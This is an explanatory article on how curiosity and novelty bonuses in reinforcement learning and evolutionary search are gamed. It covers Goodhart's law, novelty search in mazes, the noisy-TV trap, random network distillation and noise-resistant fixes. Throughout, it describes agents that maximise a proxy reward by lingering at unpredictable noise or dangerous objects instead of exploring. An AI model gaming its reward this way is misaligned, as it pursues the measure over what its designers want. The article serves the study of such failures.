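# How Novelty and Curiosity Objectives Get Gamed

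## What novelty and curiosity objectives measure and what they stand in for

Novelty and curiosity objectives are scoring rules that reward a search or learning program for doing or seeing something new, either in addition to its reward for progress on a task or in place of it. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards, the rule is usually a bonus for situations that the program predicts badly or has rarely visited. In evolutionary computation, where a program breeds candidate solutions over many generations, it is usually a score for how much a candidate's behavior differs from that of earlier ones. Researchers turned to these rules because an obvious score, such as distance to the goal, sometimes leads a search into a dead end and sometimes provides no guidance.

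Novelty is almost always a proxy, meaning a measurable quantity that a program optimizes in place of what its designers want. The program will raise that quantity by whatever means the environment allows, and the easiest means may have little to do with what the designers intended.

### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart remarked in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. People mostly quote anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's later wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." A university that wants good scientists may count citations, and the count is informative until scientists start writing papers to raise it.

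In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) express Goodhart's law as a model simple enough to prove results about, M = G + ξ, where G is the true goal, M is the measure, and ξ is the discrepancy between them. In most of their results, they assume ξ is random and independent of G. Optimizing the measure means keeping only the candidates with the highest M, first the top few percent, then the top fraction of a percent, and so on. If the correlation between M and G among the remaining candidates falls to about zero, further optimization is useless for the goal, which El-Mhamdi and Hoang call a weak Goodhart's law. If the correlation becomes negative, further optimization harms the goal, and they call the law strong.

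Which form appears depends on the tail of the discrepancy, meaning how often very large errors occur. Suppose the goal G lies between 0 and 1. With exponentially distributed errors, selecting on M improves G up to a point, after which M keeps rising and G stays flat. With power-law errors, where extremes are far more common, the expected G rises, then drops sharply and returns to its value without selection. By then, practically every top candidate ranks there because of a huge error. The correlation turns negative along the way because candidates with lower G need larger errors to reach the same threshold on M, and power-law errors that exceed a higher threshold tend to exceed it by more. Among the selected candidates, those with lower G therefore tend to have higher M. With normal distributions, the correlation still fades, but extremely slowly.

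A high correlation is therefore less of a comfort than it sounds. With heavy-tailed errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate, a measure that correlates with the goal at 0.9 can already backfire on anyone choosier than the top 49%, and picking the top 1% safely takes a correlation of 0.99995. They also simulated a recommendation algorithm whose designers underestimate how far users get hooked on what they watch. Across 100,000 settings of the algorithm, measure and goal correlated at 0.8. The best setting scored 56,539 on the goal, while the setting with the highest measure scored 986. (It is a toy, and they don't offer it as evidence about real recommenders.)

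The independence assumption is strong, and Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) drop it in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*. They add a benign form, in which the measure stops correlating with the goal but the goal keeps rising. They show that this form covers the case where goal and error are both normally distributed and the goal varies more than the error. They also construct a case where large errors go with low values of the goal, so that optimizing the measure drives the goal to its minimum.

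An exploration bonus may correlate with useful discovery almost everywhere and still fail if the environment contains one thing that gives a very large bonus without leading to any.

### Rewards for exploring

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent receives an observation, picks an action, and gets back the next observation and a number called the reward. The agent's rule for picking actions is its policy. Training adjusts the policy to increase the expected sum of rewards, usually giving less weight to later rewards.

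Reinforcement learning works well when random actions occasionally earn a reward, but often they don't. In *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017) tested agents on a nine-room map from the video game Doom, where the only reward was a single point for reaching a vest. From the farthest room, even a perfect route takes about 350 steps. Until an agent finds the vest, it gets zero for everything it does, so it can't tell a good attempt from a bad one.

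The standard remedy adds a second reward, which the agent computes for itself from its own experience. In the notation of Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, the agent then maximizes

total reward = task reward + β × intrinsic reward,

where β sets how much exploring counts against doing the job. The sum is a different problem from the original one. Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025), in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, point out that an intrinsic reward that never fades can pull the trained policy away from the best solution to the task, so a good bonus should be large early and shrink to nothing once the agent knows its surroundings.

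Intrinsic rewards measure different things, and one common choice is prediction error. The agent trains a model to predict the next observation from the current observation and the chosen action, and the agent's reward is the squared distance between the predicted and actual observations. Pathak and colleagues computed that distance on features learned by a network, because predicting raw pixels is hard and mostly unnecessary.

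State-novelty objectives reward an agent for reaching states it has seldom visited, without requiring it to predict anything. The agent counts its visits to each state and receives a bonus that shrinks as the count n grows, such as 1/n or 1/√n. With 1/√n, the bonus is 1 on the first visit, 0.5 on the fourth and 0.1 on the hundredth. When observations are images, states almost never repeat exactly, so researchers replace the count with a pseudo-count, an estimate of how familiar a state is that also includes visits to similar states.

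With an information gain objective, the agent holds a probability distribution over the ways the environment might work, updates it after each observation, and gets a reward equal to the size of the update. *VIME* (Houthooft, Chen and colleagues, 2016) measures that size as the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another) between the new belief and the old one. On average, this divergence equals the drop in the agent's uncertainty about the environment's dynamics.

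The three rewards differ in how they treat two kinds of uncertainty. Suppose an agent can pull a lever or toss a coin. The lever always gives the same result, either 0 or 1, but the agent does not know which at first. The coin is fair, and the agent knows that it is. One pull reveals the lever's result, so the uncertainty about the lever is reducible, or epistemic. Tossing the coin never makes the next toss easier to predict, so the uncertainty about the coin is irreducible, or aleatoric. If the agent's model learns perfectly from a single pull, the rewards are as follows.

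| Intrinsic reward | Lever, 1st pull | Lever, 10th pull | Coin, 1st toss | Coin, 10th toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error (squared) | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Visit bonus (1/√n) | 1 | 0.32 | 1 | 0.32 |
| Information gain (bits) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Prediction error keeps rewarding the agent for as long as it tosses the coin, a small version of the "noisy TV" problem, which is named after a screen full of static. The visit bonus fades at the same rate whether or not there is anything to learn. Information gain distinguishes the two cases from the start in principle, but Houthooft and colleagues note that the exact belief update is generally intractable, and their agent is rewarded for changes in an approximate belief.

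Prediction error also reflects things other than novelty. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) lists four reasons why a prediction may be wrong. The model may have seen few similar examples, the thing it predicts may be random, the model may be too simple or lack necessary information, or training may have failed to find the best version of the model. Only the first makes the error useful as an exploration bonus, but the agent receives a single number that combines all four.

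Prediction error can be a very useful exploration bonus. Burda and colleagues tested it in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game where rewards lie hundreds of steps apart even under optimal play. Their method, random network distillation (RND), rewards an agent for the error a trained network makes in copying the output of a fixed random network. Their best agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms on the first level, while the best earlier methods without human demonstrations or access to the game's internal state had found about half. An agent trained on the bonus alone, without the game's score, consistently found more than half.

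### Novelty search and the hard maze

The task reward gave no guidance in the Doom map, but in other problems it gives misleading guidance. The clearest demonstration comes from evolutionary search. An evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of candidates, scores each one, lets the high scorers reproduce with small random changes, and repeats. The score usually comes from a fitness function, which measures progress toward the objective.

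Deception occurs when following that score leads the search away from the solution. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, give the example of a woven finger trap. Pulling the fingers apart tightens the trap, so one has to push them further in first. A similar problem arises when evolving a two-legged robot to walk. Early candidates all fall over, and a fitness function based on distance favors whichever falls the farthest. A candidate that swings its legs rhythmically has something that walking needs, but if it falls on the spot, it scores badly and disappears from the population. Lehman and Stanley call such useful intermediate results stepping stones. Designers can sometimes identify the stepping stones in advance and reward each one, but they are less likely to know them when the objective is more ambitious.

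Novelty search removes the fitness function and selects candidates for behaving differently from others. The experimenter first chooses a behavior descriptor, a list of numbers that summarizes what a candidate did. For a robot in a maze, this can be the two coordinates of its final position. The algorithm compares each new descriptor with those of the current population and with an archive of past behaviors that were highly novel when they first appeared. The novelty score is the mean distance to the k nearest neighbors among all of these, and the algorithm adds a candidate to the archive if its score passes a threshold.

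Suppose robots travel down a corridor, the descriptor is the stopping point in meters, and k = 3. Earlier robots stopped at 1, 2, 3 and 4 meters. A new robot that stops at 5 meters has its nearest neighbors 1, 2 and 3 meters away, so its novelty score, the mean of those distances, is 2. A robot that stops at 10 meters instead has neighbors 6, 7 and 8 meters away and scores 7. If the goal is at 5.5 meters, a fitness function would rank the robot at 5 meters higher, but novelty search ranks the one at 10 meters higher by a wide margin. This advantage shrinks as more robots stop at 10 meters. Once the first is in the archive, the next has neighbors at distances 0, 6 and 7 and scores 4.3. Once three are in the archive, a fourth scores 0.

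Lehman and Stanley tried this (with k = 15 and squared distances) on simulated robots steered by small evolved neural networks. They drew a hard maze with cul-de-sacs that run close to the goal, so that a robot has to pass through places with much lower fitness before it can get there. Fitness was simply how near the robot finished. They ran the same algorithm with the same settings 40 times under each of three scoring rules, allowing up to 250,000 evaluations per run:

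- Novelty search produced a robot that reached the goal in 39 runs, after about 35,000 evaluations on average.
- Fitness-based search succeeded in 3 runs.
- Random selection, which hands out scores without looking at the robot at all, succeeded in 4.

The difference between three and four is negligible. On this map the fitness score guided the search about as well as random selection did, which looks more like the weak form of Goodhart's law than the strong one. The same score was informative on an easier map, which fitness-based search solved in all 40 runs and random selection in only 21. Novelty search also solved the easier map every time, with about a third as many evaluations as fitness-based search. The gap between novelty and fitness was smaller for the walking robots. Over 50 runs, novelty search evolved walkers that covered an average of 4.04 meters in 15 seconds, compared with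 2.88 for fitness, and its best walker went 13.7 meters, compared with 6.8.

These results are strong evidence that a sensible-looking task score can be worthless, but weaker evidence that novelty is a good guide in general, because the experimenters' choices helped it. The descriptor in the maze was the robot's final position, which is what the task is about. When Lehman and Stanley used the fitness value itself as the descriptor, so that two robots in far-apart places counted as identical if they were equally far from the goal, novelty search solved the hard maze in only 11 of 40 runs. The maze was also fully walled, and they found that novelty search did far worse when a robot could leave it and end up somewhere new in the empty space outside. The objective is still needed, because somebody has to check each candidate against the goal to know when to stop. Novelty search also does not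 reward refining a solution after finding one, so Lehman and Stanley suggest tuning its best results with an ordinary fitness-based search.

### What each score is a proxy for

Novelty search ignores the task, but it still optimizes a novelty score. *Novelty Search with Cross-Task Collaborative Discovery* (2026) formally defines the goal of the pure method as maximizing this score instead of the objective value. Lehman and Stanley stress the same point when they distinguish their method from a random walk.

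They also openly describe their approach as a way to "identify novelty as a proxy for stepping stones." Nobody can tell beforehand which behaviors lead to the solution, so the algorithm rewards every behavior that differs from the earlier ones, in the hope that the right ones are among them. This is reasonable if there are not too many ways to differ and if the search exhausts them in a useful order. For example, once a walking robot has fallen over in every direction, it can only do something new by staying up for a while. Their algorithm encourages such an order by starting with very small networks and adding connections gradually, so that simple behaviors tend to come before complicated ones.

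Curiosity rewards stand in for learning. Prediction error is a proxy for a shortage of data, which is the only one of Burda and colleagues' four causes of error that more experience can fix. Visit counts are a proxy for ignorance. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016) describes them as guiding behavior "towards reducing uncertainty," and an agent often does not understand a state it has seldom seen, though the coin in the table is a counterexample. *From Curiosity to Competence* (2025) draws the same contrast: information gain is meant to improve the agent's model of the world, while novelty only rewards infrequently visited states. Information gain is the closest of the three to learning, but a better model of the world is seldom the final aim. Pathak and colleagues want curiosity to give an agent skills that may be useful later, and an agent can learn a great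 deal about things that will never be useful.

An exploration score has to track real exploration (finding stepping stones for novelty search, gaining knowledge for the curiosity rewards), and that exploration has to lead to what the designers wanted. A task score, such as distance to the goal, only has to meet one requirement, which is to track what the designers wanted. The indirect approach clearly worked better in the hard maze, but its extra step gives it another way to fail.

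Whether each of these objectives breaks the way task scores do is an open question, and it becomes pressing when the optimizer is good. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) show in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* that even a perfect maximizer of an intrinsic reward does not necessarily collect the most informative experience available. If an exploration score fails weakly, pursuing it only wastes effort. A strong failure would be worse, because the agent or population would explore less the harder it pursued the score.

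## How unpredictable noise captures a curious agent

Prediction error is the simplest curiosity reward, and an agent can go on collecting it forever without exploring anything. The reason lies in the algorithm, which repeats the same five steps:

1. The agent receives an observation, such as a frame of a video game, and picks an action.
2. A model forecasts the next observation from the current one and the action.
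3. The next observation arrives, and the agent computes the squared distance between it and the forecast.
4. That distance becomes the agent's intrinsic reward for the step.
5. The model trains on the new example, which improves its forecasts in similar situations, and the policy trains to collect more reward.

*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018), a companion to the RND paper, writes the reward more generally as −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to what happened next. If the model's forecasts are bell curves of a fixed width, this reduces to the squared distance between the forecast and the outcome.

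The fifth step keeps the agent exploring. The policy steers toward situations that the model predicts badly, the model learns to predict them, the reward there falls, and the policy has to look elsewhere. This works well as long as training can remove the prediction errors. In the large-scale study, Burda and colleagues trained agents on curiosity alone, with no task reward, in 54 environments. With one choice of features, the agents scored more points than random play in 75% of the Atari games. In Super Mario Bros., an agent discovered 11 levels. The agents also learned to avoid dying, because death sent them back to the start of the game, which they could already predict.

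Games may make the method look better than it is, because their designers tend to put new sights along the route to winning. In a few games, such as Atlantis and Ice Hockey, the curious agents did worse than random ones.

### The coin and the corridor

Suppose a room contains a button and a TV with a single pixel. Each press turns the pixel black (0) or white (1) with equal probability. If the model forecasts a value p, its expected squared error is ½p² + ½(1 − p)². This is smallest at p = ½, where it equals 0.25. A model that always forecasts 0 or always forecasts 1 has an expected error of 0.5. The agent's reward is the model's error, so the agent earns at least 0.25 per press on average, however long the model trains.

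Next to the room is a corridor that the model can learn. Suppose the model's error there also starts at 0.25 and halves with each visit. The agent then earns 0.25 + 0.125 + 0.0625 and so on, which adds up to 0.5 over infinitely many visits, less than it earns from three presses of the button.

| Presses or visits | Total reward from the TV | Total reward from the corridor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
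| 2 | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.4375 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 0.4995 |
| 100 | 25 | 0.5 |

Adding more corridors doesn't change much. A building with 100 of them contains a total of 50 units of reward, which the agent can also get from 200 presses. A new corridor matches the TV only on the first visit, and every familiar step on the way there earns less. An agent that weights the reward at each step 99% as heavily as the one before, a common setting, would value an endless session at the TV at 25 and endless visits to a single corridor at about 0.495.

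Lowering β, the weight on curiosity, doesn't help at the start either. Until the agent finds some task reward, curiosity is its only source of reward, and β reduces the curiosity rewards from the TV and the corridor by the same factor.

For any outcome, not just a coin flip, the expected squared error is the variance of the outcome plus the squared gap between the forecast and the average outcome. Training only closes the gap, so once the model has learned everything it can, the reward depends only on how random each situation is. Burda and colleagues note that with the −log p version, an agent with a perfect model seeks the transitions with the highest entropy (a measure of randomness). Real observations also have many pixels, and their errors add up. Pathak and colleagues shrank their game frames to 42 by 42 pixels. If each of those 1,764 pixels were a fair coin flip, the agent would earn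 a reward of 441 per step.

This is closer to the strong form of Goodhart's law than to the weak one, because the agent spends more time at the TV and explores less as its policy gets better at maximizing the reward.

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of artificial curiosity, had by 1990 built an agent whose reward was proportional to its prediction error (Schmidhuber, 2010). A year later, he saw that such an agent might settle wherever errors stay high because of noise or a weak predictor. *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (Schmidhuber, 1991) therefore describes an agent that seeks improvements in its predictions, an idea behind many later fixes. This agent could outperform earlier systems in an artificial environment with random outcomes.

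The screen example came later, in *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention* (2007). The paper contrasts an agent sitting in front of a screen of white noise with one that always stays in the dark. The first can predict nothing and the second can predict everything, but neither discovers anything.

### Features that leave out the noise

Pathak and colleagues tried to keep noise out of what the agent predicts. They imagine an agent watching leaves move in a breeze. No model will forecast the position of every leaf, so an agent that predicts pixels stays curious about the leaves forever, even though they don't affect it. They argue that good features should cover whatever the agent controls and whatever affects it, such as a car with another driver, and leave out everything else.

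The features come from a side task called inverse dynamics, in which a network guesses the agent's action from the observations before and after it. The network first turns each observation into a list of 288 numbers, then guesses the action from the two lists. Training only improves these guesses, so the lists come to hold information that helps identify the action, such as how the walls shifted between frames. Fluttering leaves don't help with the guess, so training doesn't push the network to encode them. A second network predicts the next list from the current list and the action, and its squared error is the curiosity reward.

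To test this, Pathak and colleagues started the agent 270 steps from the vest in the nine-room Doom map and covered 40% of its view with white noise. The agent with inverse-dynamics features still got a perfect score. An agent that predicted raw pixels struggled, though it had solved the same task without the noise. To check whether an arbitrary bonus would also work, they replaced the curiosity reward with random numbers, and no agent reached the vest.

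This is good evidence that the features filter out static, but the test was easier than one with a noisy TV. The static covered the same part of the view wherever the agent went, so it added roughly the same amount to the pixel-predicting agent's reward for every action. It could obscure the useful part of the reward, but it couldn't draw the agent to any particular place.

Inverse dynamics also doesn't quite produce the features that Pathak and colleagues asked for. An approaching car matters a great deal to the agent, but seeing it doesn't help infer the agent's last action. Burda and colleagues list as a possible drawback that the features may omit important things the agent can't immediately affect.

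A TV with a remote control causes the opposite problem, because inverse dynamics removes noise unrelated to the agent but keeps noise that the agent triggers. If one of the agent's actions changes the channel, a changed picture is the best clue that the agent took that action. In the simplest version, the network encodes each frame separately, so it can detect the change only if different channels produce different features. The features therefore have to describe what is on the screen. If the next channel is random, those features are unpredictable, and every press produces a new prediction error.

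After seeing no sign of the problem in the games of the large-scale study, Burda and colleagues built this case in a 3D maze. The maze had nine rooms, and the agent earned a single point for reaching the room farthest from the start. The agent never found the goal in any trial without curiosity, but typically learned to reach it every time when curiosity was added. They then put a TV in the maze and gave the agent an extra action that switched it to a random channel. They tried both inverse-dynamics features and the output of a fixed random network, and report that the TV drastically slowed learning.

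Even so, agents that ran for long enough sometimes reached the goal consistently. Burda and colleagues don't explain why, but the likely reason is that a policy in training still takes some actions at random, unlike the perfect maximizer in the coin example. It can therefore stumble on the goal and find a reward that may be worth more than the TV, depending on β. The paper's curves average three runs by default, which is too few to tell how often agents leave the TV for the goal.

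### Traps without a television

Noise can capture a curious agent even if it isn't truly random, because the reward depends on what the model fails to predict. Burda and colleagues point out that a poor learning algorithm, too simple a model or missing information can cause the same problem.

Suppose a bell rings on every second press of a button and falls silent before the agent can press again. The bell is regular, but the current observation doesn't show whether the last press rang it, a condition researchers call partial observability. A model without memory can do no better than forecast a ½ chance of ringing, so the agent earns 0.25 per press forever, as with the coin.

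The limit can also lie in the model. Suppose a lamp lights up when exactly one of two switches is on. A linear model, which can only add up a separate contribution from each switch, can't represent that rule. If the four combinations are equally common, its best forecast is ½ for all of them, and the error is 0.25 again. Even a small neural network could learn the rule, and then the reward would disappear. So whether something works as a noisy TV depends on the agent's model as well as on the world, and a rich environment will probably always contain something too hard for the model.

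A little true randomness can be enough to capture a curious agent. In their RND experiments on Atari games, Burda and colleagues used "sticky actions," where the game sometimes repeats the agent's previous action instead of the new one, so that an agent can't simply memorize a sequence of moves. For comparison, they also trained an agent that predicted features of the next frame, keeping the rest of the method the same. In Montezuma's Revenge, this agent went back and forth between two rooms. Near the boundary, it couldn't know whether one more step would take it across, and because crossing replaces the whole screen, this slight uncertainty led to a very large prediction error.

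The agent finished with an average score of 400, compared with 8,152 for RND. In Private Eye, where Burda and colleagues saw similar behavior, the scores were 33 and 8,666. Neither game had a TV added to it. The randomness was there for a good methodological reason, and the agent found the one place where it produced a curiosity reward.

### Random network distillation

RND avoids forecasting. Its fixed random network, the target, turns each observation into a list of numbers, and its trained network, the predictor, learns from the agent's past observations to produce the same list. The numbers can be arbitrary, as long as the predictor's error is lower on observations like those it has trained on than on unfamiliar ones.

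Burda and colleagues tested this on images of handwritten digits. They trained the predictor on a mixture of zeros and one other digit, keeping the total number of images constant. The more examples of the other digit the mixture contained, the smaller the predictor's error on new images of that digit, so the error can serve as a rough measure of how unfamiliar something is.

RND was meant to remove two of the unwanted causes of prediction error. The target network always gives the same output for the same input, so the right answer isn't random. Because the experimenters design both networks, they can also make sure that the predictor is capable of copying the target. At the room boundary in Montezuma's Revenge, an RND agent can't predict which room comes next either, but it has seen both rooms many times, so neither gives it much reward. The one-pixel TV stops giving reward for the same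 reason, because it has only two pictures to show.

When the screen is full of static, the target's output for each frame is fixed, but the frames keep changing. Twenty black-and-white pixels can form about a million different pictures, and the number that 1,764 pixels can form has more than 500 digits. The agent will practically never see the same picture twice, so it keeps earning a bonus unless the predictor learns to copy the target on static in general.

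Burda and colleagues discuss the objection that a sufficiently good RND predictor might match the target on every possible input, so the bonus would vanish even for novel states. They took the digit experiment as evidence that ordinary training doesn't generalize that far. But the same limit should mean that fresh static keeps producing a bonus.

RND agents also found a way to collect the bonus without a TV. Once an agent had collected all the points it could reliably get, it often kept playing with dangerous objects. In Montezuma's Revenge, it jumped back and forth over a moving skull and got on and off disappearing bridges. Burda and colleagues suggest that such moments are hard to achieve and so remain rare in the agent's experience, which would keep the bonus high.

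Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*, measured how noise affects RND. They combined RND with PPO, a standard training algorithm, and compared this combination with single-goal contrastive RL (SGCRL), which has no exploration bonus. An SGCRL agent is given one goal state and learns a numerical description of every state, with similar descriptions for states that tend to follow one another. It heads for states whose descriptions are similar to the goal's. At first nearly every state qualifies, but the similarity fades for states the agent has passed through without finding the goal.

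The test was a four-room maze on an 11-by-11 grid, with the start in the top left corner and the goal in the bottom right. The agent's observation included an extra number, which the environment drew at random from 0 to 11 at every step in the bottom left room and kept at zero in the other rooms. Coverage is the share of all grid cells that the agents visited in 300,000 steps. The noisy version counts a cell separately for each value of the extra number.

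| | PPO with RND | SGCRL |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage without noise (121 cells) | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| Coverage with noise (371 cells) | 0.91 | 0.36 |
| Success rate without noise | 90% | 98% |
| Fall in success rate with noise | about 11% | about 8% |

The cell counts imply that the noisy room contains 275 of the maze's 371 cells. The RND agents visited about 338 cells on average, including at least 240 in the noisy room, while the SGCRL agents visited about 134 in the whole maze. RND agents also spent two to four times as much of each episode in the noisy room as SGCRL agents did, and continued to do so after finding the goal. Researchers often use coverage to measure how well an agent explores, and the noise improved RND's score on that measure.

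Success rates fell by similar amounts for both methods, so RND's extra visits to the noisy room did little harm to its performance. One reason may be that the maze is small. In the classic four-room layout, the noisy room also lies on one of the two routes to the goal, so the agent can waste many steps there and still arrive. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the bonus, because the two methods use different training algorithms.

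### The noisy TV in human experiments

Researchers have long believed that people aren't captured by noisy TVs. Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments* by having people explore an environment with a large random region.

The world had 61 states, each shown as an image with three disks below it. The participant moved between images by clicking the disks. Six of the images formed a path to the goals. On most of these six, one disk led a step forward, another led to a pair of trap images whose exit returned to the start of the path, and the third did nothing. On the fourth image, the third disk instead led to a random one of 50 other images, none of which offered any money. On each of these 50, one disk always led back to the path, and the other two led to another of the 50 at random.

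Participants had to reach a goal five times. They knew there were three goals, worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs, but not that the path would almost always take them to the same one. The researchers randomized the value of that goal, which split participants into 2-franc, 3-franc and 4-franc groups. After their first success, members of the 2-franc group had good reason to keep looking for something better, while members of the 4-franc group had already found the best prize.

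The researchers analyzed 57 of the 63 participants, with 21, 19 and 17 in the three groups. They excluded two people who hadn't finished and four who had taken more than three times their group's average number of actions in the later rounds, which they interpreted as inattention. Three of those four were in the 4-franc group, so the exclusions may have hidden some of the most persistent wandering.

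In the first round, people learned to avoid the traps, but they spent more time in the random region in the second half of their search than in the first. In later rounds, the less their goal was worth, the longer they searched and the larger the share of that time they spent in the random region. The 2-franc group did not shorten its search between rounds, although participants could in theory have worked out that the region was random. Some people in the 4-franc group also kept going to the random region, even though they had nothing left to gain.

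The participants weren't simply lost. At the end, they drew the connections between images on a sheet, and 30 of the 57 drew the entire path correctly. The sheet included one image from the random region, which 28% connected to the right point on the path. Half of that 28% had never made that transition, so they must have understood the region well enough to infer it.

Modirshanechi and colleagues then compared three possible intrinsic rewards:

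- Novelty is −log of the share of all visits that went to the current image.
- Surprise is −log of the probability of the current image, given the previous image and the action.
- Information gain is the size of the change in the participant's beliefs about how the images connect.

Suppose someone spends half the time spread evenly over the 50 random images and the other half spread evenly over the six path images. Each random image then accounts for 1% of all visits and has a novelty of 4.6 (using natural logarithms), while each path image has a novelty of 2.5. Novelty depends only on each image's share of visits, so these numbers stay the same however long the person continues, unlike the 1/√n visit bonus, which fades. Surprise doesn't fade either, staying at about 3.9 for a random jump and zero for a step with a known outcome. Information gain goes to zero once the person knows that the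 jumps are random. A lasting attraction to the region is therefore evidence against information gain as the motive, but it doesn't show whether the motive is novelty or surprise.

To do that, the researchers fitted a learning model with each reward, and one with no intrinsic reward, to the individual choices of two-thirds of the participants, then tested the models on the rest. The novelty model predicted choices clearly better than the others, both overall and within each group, and the information gain model came second. The novelty model predicted more than 40% of single choices in the first round and more than 60% in the last, compared with 33% for random guessing. It has 27 free parameters, and Modirshanechi and colleagues present it as a summary of the data that may not match how people actually think. They also stress that their random region is more like flipping through channels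 that each show something new than staring at static, and they compare it to endless scrolling on social media.

People seemed more sensible in an earlier experiment. In *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration*, Ten, Kaushik and colleagues (2021) analyzed data from 382 people who played an online guessing game. On each turn, the participant picked one of four families of monsters, guessed which of two foods one of its members liked, and found out whether the guess was right. In three families, the monsters' appearance determined which food they liked, with a rule of different difficulty for each family. In the fourth, the answers were random. After 15 compulsory rounds with each family, participants had 250 free choices.

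Ten and colleagues modeled these choices with two quantities: the share of correct guesses in a family over the last 15 attempts, and learning progress, which compares the earlier and later parts of those attempts. For more than 70% of participants, this model fitted better than models with only one of the quantities. Following progress also seemed to help people avoid the random family. Of those who chose mainly by progress, 64% mastered all three learnable families, compared with 35% of those who mainly preferred families where they often guessed wrong. *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration* (Poli, Meyer and colleagues, 2022) likewise found that people stayed longer with a sequence of events while they were making progress on it, though novelty also influenced what they chose next.

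The random family still attracted plenty of attention. Ten and colleagues told about half of the participants to learn as much as they could about all four families for a test at the end. This group made 36.9% of its choices in the random family, compared with 25% for an even split. The other participants, who could do as they liked, made 23.4% of their choices there. People who were trying to learn apparently took a high error rate as a sign that there was a lot left to learn, the same mistake an agent makes when it is rewarded for prediction error.

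The two experiments disagree less than their titles suggest, because the tasks gave participants different information. In the monster game, participants learned whether each guess was right, so they could easily tell whether they were improving. The random family was one of four clearly marked options, and it offered little new after the first few rounds. Ten and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't properly test novelty, because a family's familiarity depended entirely on the participant's earlier choices. In the image world, participants got no score for how well they understood it. Its random region contained 50 different pictures, and as far as participants knew, one of them might have led to a better prize.

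## Curiosity rewards that try to ignore noise

A reward resists noise if it fades once the agent has learned all it can, even when outcomes stay unpredictable. Information gain has this property in theory. If the agent already knows that a coin is fair, a toss teaches it nothing about the coin. Suppose instead that it considers every probability of heads between 0 and 1 equally likely. Heads and tails are then equally likely on the first toss, so the agent has 1 bit of uncertainty about the result. Knowing the coin's bias would still leave 0.721 bits on average (exactly 1/(2 ln 2)), because the toss would still be random. The expected information gain from the first toss is the difference, 0.279 bits.

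If the coin lands heads, the agent raises its probability of heads to 2/3. Its uncertainty about the second toss is then 0.918 bits. Knowing the bias would again leave 0.721 bits of uncertainty, so the second toss is expected to give the agent 0.197 bits of information about the bias. These amounts are the same if the first toss lands tails.

| Toss | Expected information gain (bits) | Total so far |
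|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.279 | 0.279 |
| 2nd | 0.197 | 0.476 |
| 3rd | 0.153 | 0.629 |
| 10th | 0.060 | 1.23 |
| 100th | 0.007 | about 2.7 |

The total information gained about the coin's bias keeps growing, but only by about half a bit each time the number of tosses doubles. An agent that maximizes information gain would soon switch from tossing the coin to a more informative action.

This calculation is easy because the coin has a single unknown number. For a neural network with millions of unknown numbers, the exact update is intractable, so the fixes below replace information gain with a quantity that is easier to compute. Each fix can fail when that quantity differs from the true information gain.

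### Disagreement between models

Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019), in *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, train five models to predict the same next observation. The models start from different random settings and train on different random samples of the agent's experience. The reward is the variance of their predictions:

reward = average over the models of ‖prediction − average prediction‖²

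The formula doesn't use the actual outcome. Suppose five models initially forecast 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 for a fair coin, which gives a variance of 0.02. After many tosses, all five forecast close to 0.5, so the reward is close to zero, although each model still has a squared error of about 0.25 on every toss. In an unfamiliar place, the models disagree because they have had no common data to make their forecasts similar.

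To check this, Pathak and colleagues used images of handwritten digits. A picture of a 0 always led to another 0, and a picture of a 1 led to a random digit from 2 to 9. Prediction error stayed higher for the 1s even after training converged, while disagreement fell to almost zero for both. In the 3D maze with a TV and a remote control, the disagreement agent did better than a prediction-error agent when the TV was present and about as well when it was absent.

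Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2022) later gave the method a harder test in *How to Stay Curious while avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation*. They added an action to the games Mario and Space Invaders that replaced the next frame with a random photograph. Ensembles had held up in a simple grid world, where the same kind of action scrambled about half of the observation, but they broke down in the video games. They did even worse in Mario when the pictures were uniform static. Mavor-Parker and colleagues suggest that the ensemble stops estimating reducible uncertainty well when the trap contains a great many new states. Judging from the formula, a likely reason is that the models take the current frame as input. After a random photograph, all five have to predict from a picture they have never seen, and nothing forces them to agree.

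Five models also use more parameters than one. *Variational Dynamic for Self-Supervised Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) compared an ensemble with 26.47 million parameters to a single prediction model with 2.65 million.

### Subtracting the noise

Mavor-Parker and colleagues propose a cheaper method, which they call an aleatoric mapping agent (AMA). One network predicts both the next observation and the variance of its own error, and the agent subtracts the variance from the error:

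reward = ‖observation − prediction‖² − η × (sum of the predicted variances)

For the fair coin, the network should learn to predict 0.5 with a variance of 0.25. With η = 1, the reward for each toss is then 0.25 − 0.25 = 0.

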